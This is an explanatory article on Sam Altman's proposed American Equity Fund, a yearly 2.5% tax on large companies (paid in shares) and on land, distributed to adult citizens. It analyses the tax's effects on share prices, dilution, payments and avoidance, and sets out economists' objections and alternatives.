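# Sam Altman's American Equity Fund: a yearly tax paid in company shares

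## What Altman proposed, 2017 to 2021

The American Equity Fund is a public fund that Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, proposed for the United States in March 2021. Every year, large companies would give the fund 2.5% of their value in their own shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all adult citizens. The plan resembles a universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, but much of the payment would be in shares, and the amount would rise and fall with the value of American companies and land. Congress has never enacted a similar plan.

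### The 2017 post

On 27 November 2017, before he proposed the fund, Altman set out its aim in a short blog post, *American Equity*. He was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. He asked for feedback on the idea that every adult citizen should get a yearly share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. He compared the country to a joint-stock company, whose many owners work toward the same goal because they all gain when it does well. He also pointed to the Homestead Acts, under which the government gave farmland to settlers. He argued that people then needed farmland to build wealth, and that today they need money.

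The payments would start at a few hundred dollars per citizen per year and rise to 10–20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled. US GDP per person was then about $60,000 a year, so after it doubled the payments would come to $12,000–24,000 a year for each person, and more for each adult citizen. Quartz, reporting on the post, put all existing US social spending at about 19% of GDP.

Altman said little about where the money would come from. In a footnote to his post, he suggested taxing capital and labour at the same rates and eventually replacing some aid programmes. Quartz likened the plan to the oil funds of Alaska and Norway, but those are public wealth funds, which invest oil revenue for the public, and Altman named no similar source of revenue. HackerNoon's *Re: Sam Altman's American Equity* objected that GDP is only a way of accounting, so there is no pot of it to draw from. Governments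 do spend a share of GDP every year, but they first have to tax or borrow it, and Altman did not specify from whom.

### Why tax companies and land

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021), published on 16 March 2021, starts from a forecast about wages. Altman expects software that can think to do more and more of the work that people now do. The price of many kinds of labour will then fall toward zero, because few employers will pay a person much more than a machine costs for the same task. Income that used to go to workers will go to whoever owns the machines, the companies that run them and the land they stand on.

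Cheap labour also makes goods cheap, because wages are the main cost at many stages of production. In Altman's example, robots build a house on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials from the site. The house costs little more than renting the robots, and the rent is lower still if other robots built them. The essay's title refers to Moore's law, the decades-long pattern of computer chips doubling in power for the same price about every two years. Altman asks the reader to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving at that pace. Taken literally, that means five halvings in a decade, which would leave prices at about 3% of their starting level.

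So far the evidence for such a fall comes from the price of AI itself. In a later post, *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. That is much faster than Moore's law, but AI is only one input. Housing, healthcare and higher education, which Altman says have become much more expensive in recent decades, also depend on land, regulation and people's time.

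Altman bases his conclusion about tax on his forecast about wages. Governments have traditionally dealt with inequality through progressive income taxes, which take a larger share of larger incomes. He writes that this has not worked very well, "for a variety of reasons" that he does not list, and that it will work "much, much worse" when jobs produce little of the economy's value. His argument is incomplete, because an income tax can in principle reach dividends and capital gains as well as wages. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, helped to complete it in a seminar with Altman, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale said that in practice the US income tax has been shifting from capital to labour, so raising more money through it mostly means raising more from workers.

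Altman has kept to this diagnosis. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reported that he repeated it to a conference of infrastructure investors. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that automation could cause a collapse in revenue from the wage and payroll taxes that pay for Social Security and Medicaid.

### The tax on companies

Altman reasons that if income is the wrong thing to tax, the state should tax the assets that will hold most of the wealth. He expects those to be land and companies, particularly companies that use AI. He calls the design "an idea in the spirit of a conversation starter" and leaves several of its terms unspecified.

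The tax applies to companies "above a certain valuation", but Altman gives no figure. Each of these companies owes 2.5% of its market value every year, paid in shares. The SEC, the US securities regulator, defines market value (or market capitalization) as the price of one share times the number of shares outstanding. Altman thinks the easiest way to pay would be to issue new shares.

Suppose a company has a billion shares that trade at $100 each, for a market value of $100 billion, and owes $2.5 billion in tax for the year. It pays by issuing about 25.6 million new shares to the fund, which now holds 2.5% of the enlarged total. The company spends no cash, and its factories and staff are unaffected. The existing shareholders bear the cost. Someone who held 10% of the company now holds 9.75%, and if the company's total value hasn't changed, each share is now worth about $97.50.

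This is called dilution. *Equity dilution*, from Canada's state development bank, BDC, describes it as a fall in existing shareholders' percentage of ownership, voting power and value per share. When a company sells new shares, the buyers' money makes up for some or all of the loss. Under a share tax, nobody pays for the new shares, so existing shareholders bear the full loss every year.

One of Altman's two reasons for preferring a tax paid in shares to a tax on profits is that companies can disguise profits, defer them or book them offshore, and profits often have little to do with the share price. A listed company's market value is public on every trading day. At the GovAI seminar he said, in a point he had cut from the essay, that a wealth tax on people "would be great" but is too hard to administer, whereas companies have a share price.

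His other reason, which he calls the critical difference, is about incentives. "Everyone who owns a share in Amazon wants the share price to rise", he writes, so a country of shareholders would want its companies to succeed. At the seminar, he said that someone given $3,000 would resent Jeff Bezos for getting richer if Amazon's shares rose by 25%, but would welcome the rise if given an Amazon share instead. Altman had seen this in Silicon Valley, where employees paid in stock commit for longer than those on high cash salaries.

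The two reasons support different parts of the plan. The measurement argument supports basing the tax on market value, whether companies pay in shares or in money. The incentive argument supports giving citizens shares, which a government could also do by buying them on the market with the proceeds of an ordinary profits tax. If companies pay in new shares, though, even a company with no profits and little cash can pay, and the government doesn't have to buy the shares.

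### The tax on land

Landowners would pay in dollars, since land cannot issue shares. They would owe 2.5% a year of the value of all privately held land. Altman would prefer a land-value tax, which excludes the value of buildings. A family whose home is worth $500,000, including $200,000 for the land, would owe $5,000 a year, and adding a second storey would not raise the tax.

The idea comes from Henry George, the American political economist who published *Progress and Poverty* in 1879. George argued that most taxes discourage the thing they fall on, so a tax on wheat leads farmers to grow less of it. Land is different because its quantity is fixed. According to the economics reference site Econlib, the value of a vacant lot comes from demand for a limited supply, not from any effort or sacrifice by the owner, so taxing that value cannot reduce the amount of land. George also thought the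 tax was just, calling land value "the creation of the community" in a passage reprinted in Wealth and Want's *Direct Taxes*. Altman similarly argues that land gains value from the companies, public transport, restaurants and coffee shops around it, and that it is fair to share the gain because the landowner did not do all that work.

George wanted to tax away the whole rent of land, which would drive the price of land to zero. Altman's 2.5% tax is far milder, but it rests on the same claim that landowners do not create land value, which is not always true. Econlib's counterexample is Disney, which bought a large area in Florida and made it valuable by building Disney World there. Under George's tax, the company would have been taxed on value it had created, and it might never have built the park. Most landowners are not in Disney's position, and even Milton Friedman, who generally opposed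 taxes, called a tax on the unimproved value of land "the least bad tax".

Someone still has to value the land. Altman suggests using either a corps of federal assessors or the local governments that already assess property. He would check local assessments against sales. If too many properties in a district sold for much more or much less than the official estimate, the authorities would reassess all the others there. If separating the value of land from that of buildings proved too difficult, he would tax the two together at a lower rate. Part of George's case for taxing land would not apply to this combined tax, because taxing buildings discourages construction.

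### Payments and safeguards

Each citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of dollars and company shares and could use it for anything, including education, healthcare, housing or starting a business. Altman thinks the two taxes might replace most others over a long period.

He adds rules for the problems he foresees, though he works out none of them in detail.

- **Moving abroad.** A company might relocate to escape the tax. Altman proposes "a simple test" based on the percentage of its revenue that comes from America. He does not give the percentage.
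- **Staying private.** A tax on listed companies alone would give firms a reason never to list. Private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could therefore let their tax build up, in equity, for a limited number of years until they go public. Those that stay private for a long time could settle in cash.
- **Raising the rate.** Voters who receive the payments could keep voting for larger ones. Altman wants a constitutional amendment that fixes the permitted range of the tax, and he adds that the rate on companies must stay well below their average growth rate.
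- **Selling the future.** Nobody could sell, pledge or borrow against payments still to come. In 2017 he had listed this as an open question. Without the ban, people in need of money could sign away a lifetime of distributions for one lump sum, and the wealth would collect in a few hands again.

The tax gives companies a reason to hand money to shareholders instead of investing it in growth. A company that pays out $10 billion in dividends is worth roughly $10 billion less afterwards, so it owes about $250 million less in tax that year. Altman calls this a larger problem than offshoring but has no rule to prevent it.

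The tax would start low and reach 2.5% only when GDP had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. Altman noted that the last such rise, up to 2019, took 13 years, an average of 3.2% a year. The US economy grew that fast only before adjusting for inflation, so on his measure rising prices alone would bring the full rate closer. He expected AI to make the wait much shorter.

### The $13,500 sum

Altman estimates what the fund could pay in 2031. He starts with $50 trillion of US companies and $30 trillion of private land, and assumes that both will double in ten years. He writes that this matches the average growth of companies over the past century. It is somewhat faster than the historical rate for land, but he expects buyers to value land more, as one of the few truly finite assets, once they understand the changes AI is causing. He then takes off 15%, because investors will pay less for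 an asset that is taxed every year. He prints only the inputs and the result, but the steps are easy to retrace.

| | Companies | Land | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Doubled over a decade | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| Less 15% | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
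| Per adult (250 million) | $8,500 in shares | $5,100 in cash | $13,600 |

Altman puts each payment at about $13,500. More than a third would be cash and the rest shares, which the recipient could keep or sell. For comparison, the federal government collected about $4 trillion in taxes in 2021.

The calculation assumes that the fund pays out everything it receives each year, rather than keeping some invested to grow, as Norway's oil fund does. It also counts US companies of every size, although the tax would exempt those below the threshold, and this makes the company column too high by an unknown amount. Leaving out private companies has the opposite effect, because the total is based on market capitalization.

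The timing of the full rate matters more. The table applies the full 2.5% in the tenth year, but under Altman's phase-in the full rate applies only once GDP has grown by 50%. For that to happen within ten years, the economy would have to grow by 4.1% a year, faster than the 3.2% in his own comparison. The doubling of values matters even more. At 2021 values, with the same 15% taken off, the payment is $6,800.

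Altman expected the money to buy much more than these figures suggest, because technology would by then have made goods and services far cheaper. He also thought the payment could be much higher if AI sped up growth. He explained the 15% less than any other input. He called it "a reasonable assumption" and said values would need only a few years to recover, but gave no calculation for either claim.

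## What a 2.5% share tax would do to prices and payments

Altman assumes the tax would lower share prices by 15%, which looks too low. Economists have a standard way to estimate how much a yearly tax lowers an asset's price, and in 2021 two of them applied it to a much smaller version of the same tax.

### The closest academic design

*A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (2021), by the University of California, Berkeley economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, proposed that large companies pay 0.2% of their market value every year. Their proposal is separate from Altman's.

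Their tax would cover all listed companies headquartered in G20 countries, and private companies worth more than $1 billion. A company could pay in cash or in new shares, which the securities regulator would resell on the market. Either way, governments would receive cash, about $180 billion a year across the G20, including $60 billion in the United States. *Top incomes and tax policy* (Saez and Zucman, 2024) restates the proposal with the same rate.

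Altman's 2.5% rate is 12.5 times Saez and Zucman's 0.2%. His tax applies only to companies in one country, and his fund would give the shares to citizens instead of selling them. But both taxes work the same way for existing shareholders, so the method behind the smaller tax also applies to the larger one. Saez and Zucman point out that US mutual funds charged investors an average annual fee of about 0.5% of assets in 2018, more than twice their proposed tax. A 2.5% tax would be five times that fee.

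### How far prices would fall

Investors price a share by what they expect to receive from it, so if new shares will shrink their stake every year, they will pay less as soon as they learn of the tax. Saez and Zucman estimate the price drop by dividing the tax rate by the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent 0.2% tax lowers prices by 0.2/4, or 5%.

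That shortcut works only for small taxes. At 2.5% it gives a fall of 62.5%, and at 5% it gives 125%, which is impossible. The tax is a percentage of market value, so when the price falls, the tax bill falls too, and the shortcut ignores this. A version that holds at higher rates needs four symbols:

- *D* is what the company will pay out to its shareholders over the coming year.
- *r* is the discount rate.
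- *g* is the yearly growth rate of the payouts.
- *t* is the yearly tax rate.

Without the tax, the standard formula for the price is *D* / (*r* − *g*). If a company will pay out $4 per share, investors demand 9% and payouts grow by 5% a year, the share is worth 4/0.04, or $100. With the tax, existing shareholders lose a fraction *t* of their stake each year, so the payouts on that stake grow at *g* − *t* instead of *g*. The price becomes *D* / (*r* − *g* + *t*), and the fall, as a fraction of the old price, is

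*t* / (*r* − *g* + *t*)

At 0.2% this gives 4.8%, close to Saez and Zucman's 5%. At 2.5%, the $100 share drops to about $61.50, a fall of 38%.

A fall of only 15% would require *r* − *g* to be about 14%. In this model *r* − *g* is also the yearly payout as a share of the price, so companies would have to trade at only seven times what they pay out each year. The same formula works for land, with rent in place of payouts. The table repeats Altman's calculation for 2031 ($160 trillion of companies and land, 250 million adults) with different values of *r* − *g*.

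| *r* − *g* | Fall in price | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56% | $7,100 |
| 3% | 45% | $8,700 |
| 4% | 38% | $9,850 |
| 6% | 29% | $11,300 |
| 14% | 15% | $13,600 |

At 4%, the payment would be about $9,850, roughly a quarter less than Altman's $13,500, with about $6,150 in shares and $3,700 in cash.

Neither Altman nor Saez and Zucman made this calculation. It assumes that payouts grow at a constant rate forever, that investors believe the tax is permanent and demand the same return as before, that the tax doesn't change how companies are run, and that no other tax falls. If the plan replaced other taxes, as Altman hopes, a cut in the tax on profits would raise payouts and reverse part of the fall in share prices. Faster growth from AI would raise prices overall, but if growth rose by more than the return investors demand did, *r* − *g* would shrink and the tax would reduce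 prices by a larger fraction.

Altman's phase-in would reduce the initial fall in share prices. If the tax stayed at zero for ten years and then jumped to 2.5%, with *r* − *g* at 4%, prices would fall by 26% when the law passed, because the loss would still be ten years away. If the rate rose gradually over those ten years, the initial fall would be between 26% and 38%. Limiting it to 15% would require a delay of about 24 years. The phase-in would not change the payment at the full rate, however, because prices would be 38% below where they would otherwise have been by the time the tax reached 2.5%.

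Whether values would recover within a few years, as Altman expects, depends on the size of the fall. If values double in a decade, they grow by 7.2% a year. At that pace, the market's total value would make up a 15% fall in a little over two years and a 38% fall in seven. The price of a single share would take longer, almost four years in the first case and eleven in the second, because companies would keep issuing new shares. Even after recovering, prices would be well below where they would have been without the tax.

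### How fast ownership changes hands

Saez and Zucman describe their tax as a slow "socialization" of companies. They estimate that a 0.2% tax would socialise 2% of a company in ten years and 20% in a hundred. A 1% tax would socialise 63% in a century. Their July 2021 draft says 73%, but this is a slip, since the draft also calculates that the original owners would keep 0.99^100 = 37%.

At 2.5%, the original owners' stakes shrink much faster. If the new shares make up 2.5% of the enlarged total, each stake shrinks by 2.5% a year and halves in about 27 years. If the company instead issues one new share for every 40 old ones, each stake shrinks to 1/1.025, or 97.6%, of its previous size every year and halves in about 28 years. Altman's wording allows either reading. In both cases, the original owners hold about 8% of the company after a century.

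Altman's fund would distribute its shares to citizens rather than keep them, and the next year's new shares would dilute those holdings along with everyone else's. A state fund that kept all the shares would own half of every large company within three decades.

Whether ownership stayed widely spread would depend on how many people sold their shares. Altman would ban people from selling future payments, but they could still sell shares they had already received. Those who needed money would probably sell quickly, and many of the buyers would be people who already had savings. The payments would still reduce poverty, but they would do less to create the country of shareholders he wants.

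### Who would bear the tax

The higher a company's price-earnings ratio, which is its market value divided by its yearly profit, the larger the tax is relative to profit. At a ratio of 10, a tax of 2.5% of market value equals 25% of profits. At a ratio of 20 it equals 50%, and at 50 it equals 125%. Saez and Zucman's 0.2% tax would equal 2%, 4% and 10% of profits at the same ratios.

A company that pays in new shares can survive a tax of 125% of its profits, but its shareholders give up more value that year than the company earns for them. The tax also lowers the ratio of share price to profits. A company that trades at 20 times its profits before the tax would trade at about 12 times after a 38% fall in its share price, and the tax would then equal 31% of its profits.

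Companies whose large profits are still to come typically have high ratios. Saez and Zucman consider it an advantage that their tax would reach such companies early, and give Amazon and Tesla as examples. But at Altman's rate, someone who buys into a young AI company that will pay its first dividend in 20 years would by then have only 60% of the original stake. The tax would therefore most lower the price of young, fast-growing companies, which may be the ones that most need to raise money by selling shares.

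Saez and Zucman explain that the people who own shares when the tax becomes law would bear most of the cost, because the share price would fall at that point. Later buyers would pay the lower price and earn a normal return. Many of the owners are retirement savers or foreign investors rather than wealthy Americans with brokerage accounts. Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024) found in *Who's Left to Tax?* that at the end of 2022 US retirement accounts held 34% of publicly traded US stock, foreign investors held 32% and taxable US accounts held only 28%.

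Foreign investors would lose as much per share as Americans and receive nothing from the fund. If they still own about a third of the market, they would bear roughly a third of the loss on listed shares. That makes the plan a better deal for Americans, though foreign governments might object. The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026) puts foreign holdings of US equities at $19.9 trillion in June 2025. This was only 18% of the Treasury's total for US equities, but that total is much broader and includes shares in investment funds.

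Within the United States, the loss would fall mostly on the rich. Saez and Zucman estimate that the 1% of adults with the highest incomes own about 30% of listed shares, including those held through pension plans. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reported that the richest 1% owned more than half of Americans' stock wealth by October 2026. Many other people would also lose money in a 38% fall. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reported that stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, up from about 30% in 2021.

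Whether someone gained overall would depend on age as well as wealth. If the tax started at its full rate in 2031 and *r* − *g* were 4%, a person with 50 years of payments ahead would break even with about $550,000 in shares and land, and a person with 15 years ahead would break even with about $285,000. Most adults would probably gain because ownership is so concentrated, but a retired couple with a large pension account and a house on expensive land might not.

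### Altman's forecast at the halfway point

US companies have grown faster than Altman forecast. He expected their total value to double from $50 trillion to $100 trillion in the ten years to March 2031, and steady growth would have brought it to about $73 trillion by 30 September 2026. Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market* (2026) puts US listed companies at $78.7 trillion on that date. They now need to grow by only about 5.5% a year to meet his forecast.

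Altman's starting figure for the market's value was probably too high, which would mean the market has grown more since then than his figure implies. Siblis Research valued the market at $40.7 trillion at the end of 2020 and $52.3 trillion a year later. By its figures, the total nearly doubled in less than six years, although some of the increase came from new listings.

The total fell by 22% in 2022, and the value of a payment in shares would have fallen with it. The September figure predates a sell-off in November 2026, from which AI shares were still recovering on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

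Altman's $30 trillion figure for land is harder to check because the available estimates cover different kinds of property and different years, but it was probably too low. The *Data release for accounting for land in the United States* estimates that private land in the 48 contiguous states was already worth about $35.5 trillion in 2016.

Farmland has roughly kept up with his forecast of doubling in a decade, which requires a 32% rise over four years. It rose by 30% between 2021 and 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Farm Business* series (2026). But the market value of land owned by unincorporated businesses fell from $9.1 trillion to $8.1 trillion over the same period (Federal Reserve, *Nonfinancial Noncorporate Business; Land at Market Value, Level*, 2026).

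The value of owner-occupied homes, including their land, rose from $41.9 trillion at the end of 2022 to $49.8 trillion in mid-2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026). That 19% increase is below the 27% needed to match Altman's pace. But the figures leave out 2021 and most of 2022, when house prices rose steeply, so homes may have kept pace over the whole period.

The number of recipients is uncertain too. Altman's 250 million is a count of all adults, but only citizens would qualify. With 270 million recipients, each payment would be 7% smaller, and with 230 million it would be 9% larger.

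A full 2.5% tax would give each of 250 million adults about $7,000 a year if prices fell by 38%, or about $9,700 if they fell by Altman's figure of 15%. These estimates use company values from September 2026 and land values from 2016. More recent land values would probably raise both amounts.

If Congress had passed the plan when Altman published it in early 2021, the tax would still be below the full 2.5% rate but would probably reach it in 2027. GDP has grown by about 44% since then, partly because of inflation, from about $22.5 trillion to about $32.5 trillion. The 2026 figure is implied by Federal Reserve data, which put nonfinancial debt at $84.1 trillion in mid-2026, or 2.59 times GDP.

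## Economists' objections and Altman's replies

Economists have published little about the American Equity Fund itself. Altman thanks two economists, Tyler Cowen and Preston McAfee, for reviewing drafts of his essay. The fullest public exchange appears to be the GovAI seminar of early 2022, where Altman discussed the plan with William Gale. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, chaired it. Altman asked the audience to take his technological forecasts seriously but said his "economic and policy predictions are probably bad". Gale loved the idea of making everybody an owner, but had doubts, mostly about how the government would collect the tax.

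### Services that stay expensive

Altman's claim that $13,500 will buy far more in 2031 than it did in 2021 depends on falling prices. Korinek asked Gale about Baumol's cost disease, which pushes prices up. Gale's example was the haircut, which takes about as long today as it did 300 years ago. Factory workers now produce far more and earn more as a result. Barbers' pay has to keep up or they will leave for other jobs, so haircuts become more expensive. Gale thought healthcare and education, which also take a lot of people's time, would improve more slowly than computing. He added that Altman could claim victory if productivity doubled every four years in just half of the economy.

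Altman imagines AI doctors and teachers in his essay, which partly answers the objection. If software can do the work, the service no longer depends on human working time. This answer fails where customers want a person, and Altman told the seminar that people will keep paying for human contact and handmade things. The prices of those goods and services would fall least.

In *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train*, Karpf, a critic of the technology industry rather than an economist, argues that labour is not what makes housing, healthcare and college expensive. He blames high house prices on zoning rules, short-term rentals and wealthy investors. He has a point about expensive cities. In Altman's example, robots build a house on land the buyer already owns, but cheap construction does little to lower the price of land. The land tax would lower that price, but the buyer would then owe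 the tax every year.

These objections apply more to Altman's promise about living standards than to the tax itself. The fund could collect the same amount even if rent, care and tuition stayed expensive, but its payments would buy less of them.

### Ways to avoid the tax

Gale said that if the government taxed only companies and land, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a yacht does not gain value or compound. He was willing to give up some fairness for a tax that was easy to run and covered the two assets he expects to produce most future wealth. His reply answers the point about yachts but not the one about bank accounts, which can earn compound interest.

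A better reply is that the tax falls on the company, whoever owns the shares. An investor who sells shares to buy gold has to find a buyer, and the company still issues new shares to the fund the next year. Such sales cost the fund money only if they push share prices down. Companies have more effective ways to avoid the tax than investors do.

One way for a company to reduce its tax is to borrow. Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $40 billion and uses it to buy back its own shares. Its factories and sales stay the same, but its shares are now worth about $60 billion, so its yearly tax falls from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion. Altman's essay has no rule against this. Saez and Zucman, whose smaller tax has the same weakness, suggest taxing corporate bonds too. That would help, although companies could still borrow from banks.

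Companies could also do what Altman feared most and pay out cash instead of reinvesting it. Suppose shareholders demand a return of 9% a year. Without the tax, a $100 million project is worth building if it brings in $9 million a year indefinitely. With the tax, shareholders lose 2.5% of the project's value to dilution every year, so it must bring in $11.5 million a year to be worth as much to them as a $100 million dividend. Companies would stop building projects that return between 9% and 11.5%. At Saez and Zucman's rate of 0.2%, the required return would rise only to 9.2%. Altman has no remedy for this problem, which is probably the most serious objection to his plan because the payments depend on companies continuing to grow.

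Private companies are a more manageable problem. If their tax builds up until they list, as Altman suggests, a company would owe the fund about 22% of its shares after ten years, which gives it a strong reason not to list. If they pay in cash instead, someone has to decide what they are worth. Saez and Zucman propose valuing them like similar listed companies. If those trade at 20 times their profits, a private company would be valued at 20 times its own profits.

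They also point out that a company can avoid the valuation problem by paying in shares, since 2.5% of the shares is 2.5% of the company whatever its value. An owner who doesn't want partners could let the government's stake build up on paper and settle it when the company is sold, issues shares to new investors or goes public. These remedies work for a government that can wait or resell the shares, but less well for citizens, who would receive shares that are hard to price and sell. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI, whose shares have no agreed market price until it goes public.

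Robert Long, a member of the seminar audience, asked how Altman's "simple test" for companies that move abroad would work, and how anyone would calculate the percentage of Alphabet's revenue that comes from America. Altman answered that companies already report revenue by region. He hoped that all countries would eventually adopt the same rate, but called this "probably a pipe dream" because at least one country would invite companies to move there. Gale considered the international problems solvable, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

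Saez and Zucman show one way to tax foreign companies. If Toyota made 20% of its sales in Germany, Germany could charge it 20% of the full rate. At Altman's rate, that would be 0.5% of Toyota's value each year. But if the United States charged foreign companies this way and American companies the full rate, an American company with half its sales abroad could halve its tax by moving its headquarters abroad. Saez and Zucman would make it harder for companies to change nationality. The government could also charge every company according to its American sales, wherever it is based, so moving its headquarters wouldn't lower its tax. Gale's optimism therefore seems justified, although foreign companies would probably have to pay in cash.

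### Other taxes and other payments

Gale preferred Altman's plan to Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots. Gale called the robot tax "a really bad idea" because he could not say what counts as a robot, since a washing machine saves labour too. A tax on market value avoids that question.

Gale also described an alternative that would avoid most of the problems above, a value-added tax (VAT) combined with a universal basic income. Businesses pay VAT on the difference between their sales and their purchases, and generally pass it on to consumers. If the tax is 10% and each household receives $5,000 a year, a household that spends $20,000 gains $3,000, one that spends $50,000 breaks even, and one that spends $500,000 loses $45,000. Gale said his research had found that such a combination can be more progressive than the income tax.

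A VAT would not raise the return a new project needs, because businesses deduct what they spend on equipment. Nobody would have to value private companies, and a company could not avoid the tax on its American sales by moving its headquarters. Gale acknowledged that the tax would miss people who save their fortunes to found a dynasty. Altman's tax would cover those fortunes if they were in shares or land. It would not cover yachts, which a VAT would tax but Altman was content to ignore. Gale's combination looks better for funding a basic income, but it would not make anyone an owner, which was Altman's main aim.

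Gale also suggested much larger wage subsidies, under which someone who earns $10 an hour might get another $20 from the government. This would help if AI lowered wages moderately, but a subsidy set at twice the wage would add only $2 if the wage fell to $1 an hour. When Korinek asked what to do if the price of labour approached zero, Gale said he did not know and that "we would need to rethink a lot".

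Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, propose taxing capital and labour equally and adding a sales tax on the use of AI. The sales tax rate would rise if AI caused unemployment or real wages fell, and the tax would become a subsidy if real wages rose. Altman's fund, by contrast, would pay the most when share prices were high, whether or not workers were losing their jobs. Tying the rate to unemployment would be hard in practice, because someone would have to judge which job losses AI had caused. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, note that a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade has long had this problem. Few eligible people use it, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff.

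### Shares or cash

Ben Garfinkel, a GovAI researcher, asked why the government should give people shares instead of taxing capital and giving them the money. Gale answered that the choice would make little difference at first. But he thought people were more likely to save shares than cash, so over ten or twenty years many who now own nothing might build up some wealth. He described this as his impression and cited no evidence for it. Someone who kept $6,150 of shares every year and earned 5% a year on them after dilution would have about $203,000 after 20 years.

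Altman replied with his Amazon example and his comparison with Silicon Valley employees who are paid in stock. The comparison is weak because employees usually have to stay for several years to receive all their stock, and their work can affect its value. A citizen with a small stake in every large American company has neither of these reasons to feel committed to any of them. The citizen might still pay more attention to how companies are doing and vote differently, but Altman offered no evidence about citizens.

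If the benefit comes from saving, the rules of the account matter more than whether people are paid in shares or cash. The government could invest cash payments in shares by default. Under Altman's plan, recipients could sell their shares immediately.

### Who contributes and who is left out

Daniel Susskind, an economist who studies the future of work, raised what he calls the contribution problem. He argued that social solidarity depends on a feeling that everyone contributes through their work and taxes. If some people receive an income or shares without working, others may feel that the recipients contribute nothing.

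Altman agreed. He said a basic income was only half the solution and that "universal basic meaning" mattered as much or more. He hoped people would use AI to make art, games and useful things for each other, and that many would help decide what values AI should have. Nothing in the fund's design would bring this about.

Gale replied that studies of basic income find at most a small reduction in work, and he thought the benefits to poor people far outweighed this. If it was still a concern, he said, the government could add a wage subsidy or a job guarantee. Susskind, however, was asking whether recipients' neighbours would still regard them as contributing, and people can resent a payment even if it has little effect on employment.

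Altman could have given a stronger answer from his own essay. The money would come from shareholders and landowners, not from other people's wages, and he argues that society as a whole creates much of the value of land. On that view, the payment is a return on something citizens already have a claim to. But he also hopes the two taxes will eventually replace most others, in which case many workers would no longer pay taxes either.

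Another participant, Jenny Xiao, asked about countries that lack advanced AI and whose cheap labour will no longer be in demand. Altman said the world would eventually need a global solution. He guessed, with low confidence, that poor countries would gain the most from cheaper goods. Gale expected resources to flow toward the countries that lead in AI. The fund would add to that flow, because foreign shareholders would lose money and get nothing back.

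### Whether capital is undertaxed

Altman's case for taxing companies rests partly on the view that the present system relies too heavily on taxing work. Several tax analysts disputed this in 2026, in response to newer ideas rather than the 2021 fund. Angelo (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* that Altman was by then calling for a four-day week and a big new tax on rich people like himself. Bunn and Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, criticised his call for tax cuts for workers, along with other people's proposals to tax wealth and computing power. Their criticism is also relevant to the 2021 plan, which loses one of its justifications if capital already bears as much tax as labour.

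The dispute centres on estimates by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation* (2020). They put the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5–33.5%, and the rate on equipment and software at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. They calculated that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and that moving to them from the 2010s system would raise employment by 4%.

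In June 2026 Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that the 5% figure mostly reflects when companies take their deductions. Companies can deduct wages in the year they pay them, and since 2025 they have also been able to deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. Michel calls this equal treatment rather than a subsidy. The Tax Foundation also argues that the tax code does not favour automation, since companies historically had to spread equipment deductions over several years.

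Immediate deduction lowers the effective tax rate on an ordinary investment to zero. Suppose a company pays $100 million for a machine that brings in $110 million a year later, a 10% return. At a tax rate of 21%, the company saves $21 million now through the deduction and pays $23.1 million in tax a year later. It has invested $79 million of its own money and kept $86.9 million, which is still a 10% return. If the machine brings in $150 million instead, the company pays $31.5 million in tax, so the government does take a share of exceptional profits.

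Michel, by contrast, puts the combined top tax rate on company profits at about 40%, since the company pays 21% and shareholders pay up to 23.8% on what remains. That is close to the top rate of 40.8% on labour. However, taxable US accounts hold only a minority of US stock, so many shareholders do not pay the second tax, and Michel's figure is too high for them. The 5% estimate is a reasonable guide to a company's incentive to buy one more machine, but a poor guide to what profitable companies and their owners pay.

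Michel also writes that a neutral tax would exempt the ordinary return on an investment and tax anything above it at the same rate as wages. That standard may allow heavier taxes on the exceptional profits of AI companies, at least where shareholders pay no second tax on them. But Altman's tax would also fall on ordinary returns, so it would stop some worthwhile projects.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not argue for a share tax either. They favour a tax on automation that barely saves money, because such automation displaces workers without making the economy much more productive. In one scenario, they would combine this tax with a lower tax on capital. One of them, Pascual Restrepo, has also questioned taxes on computing power. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht quotes Restrepo's objection that such a tax would raise costs for everyone who uses AI.

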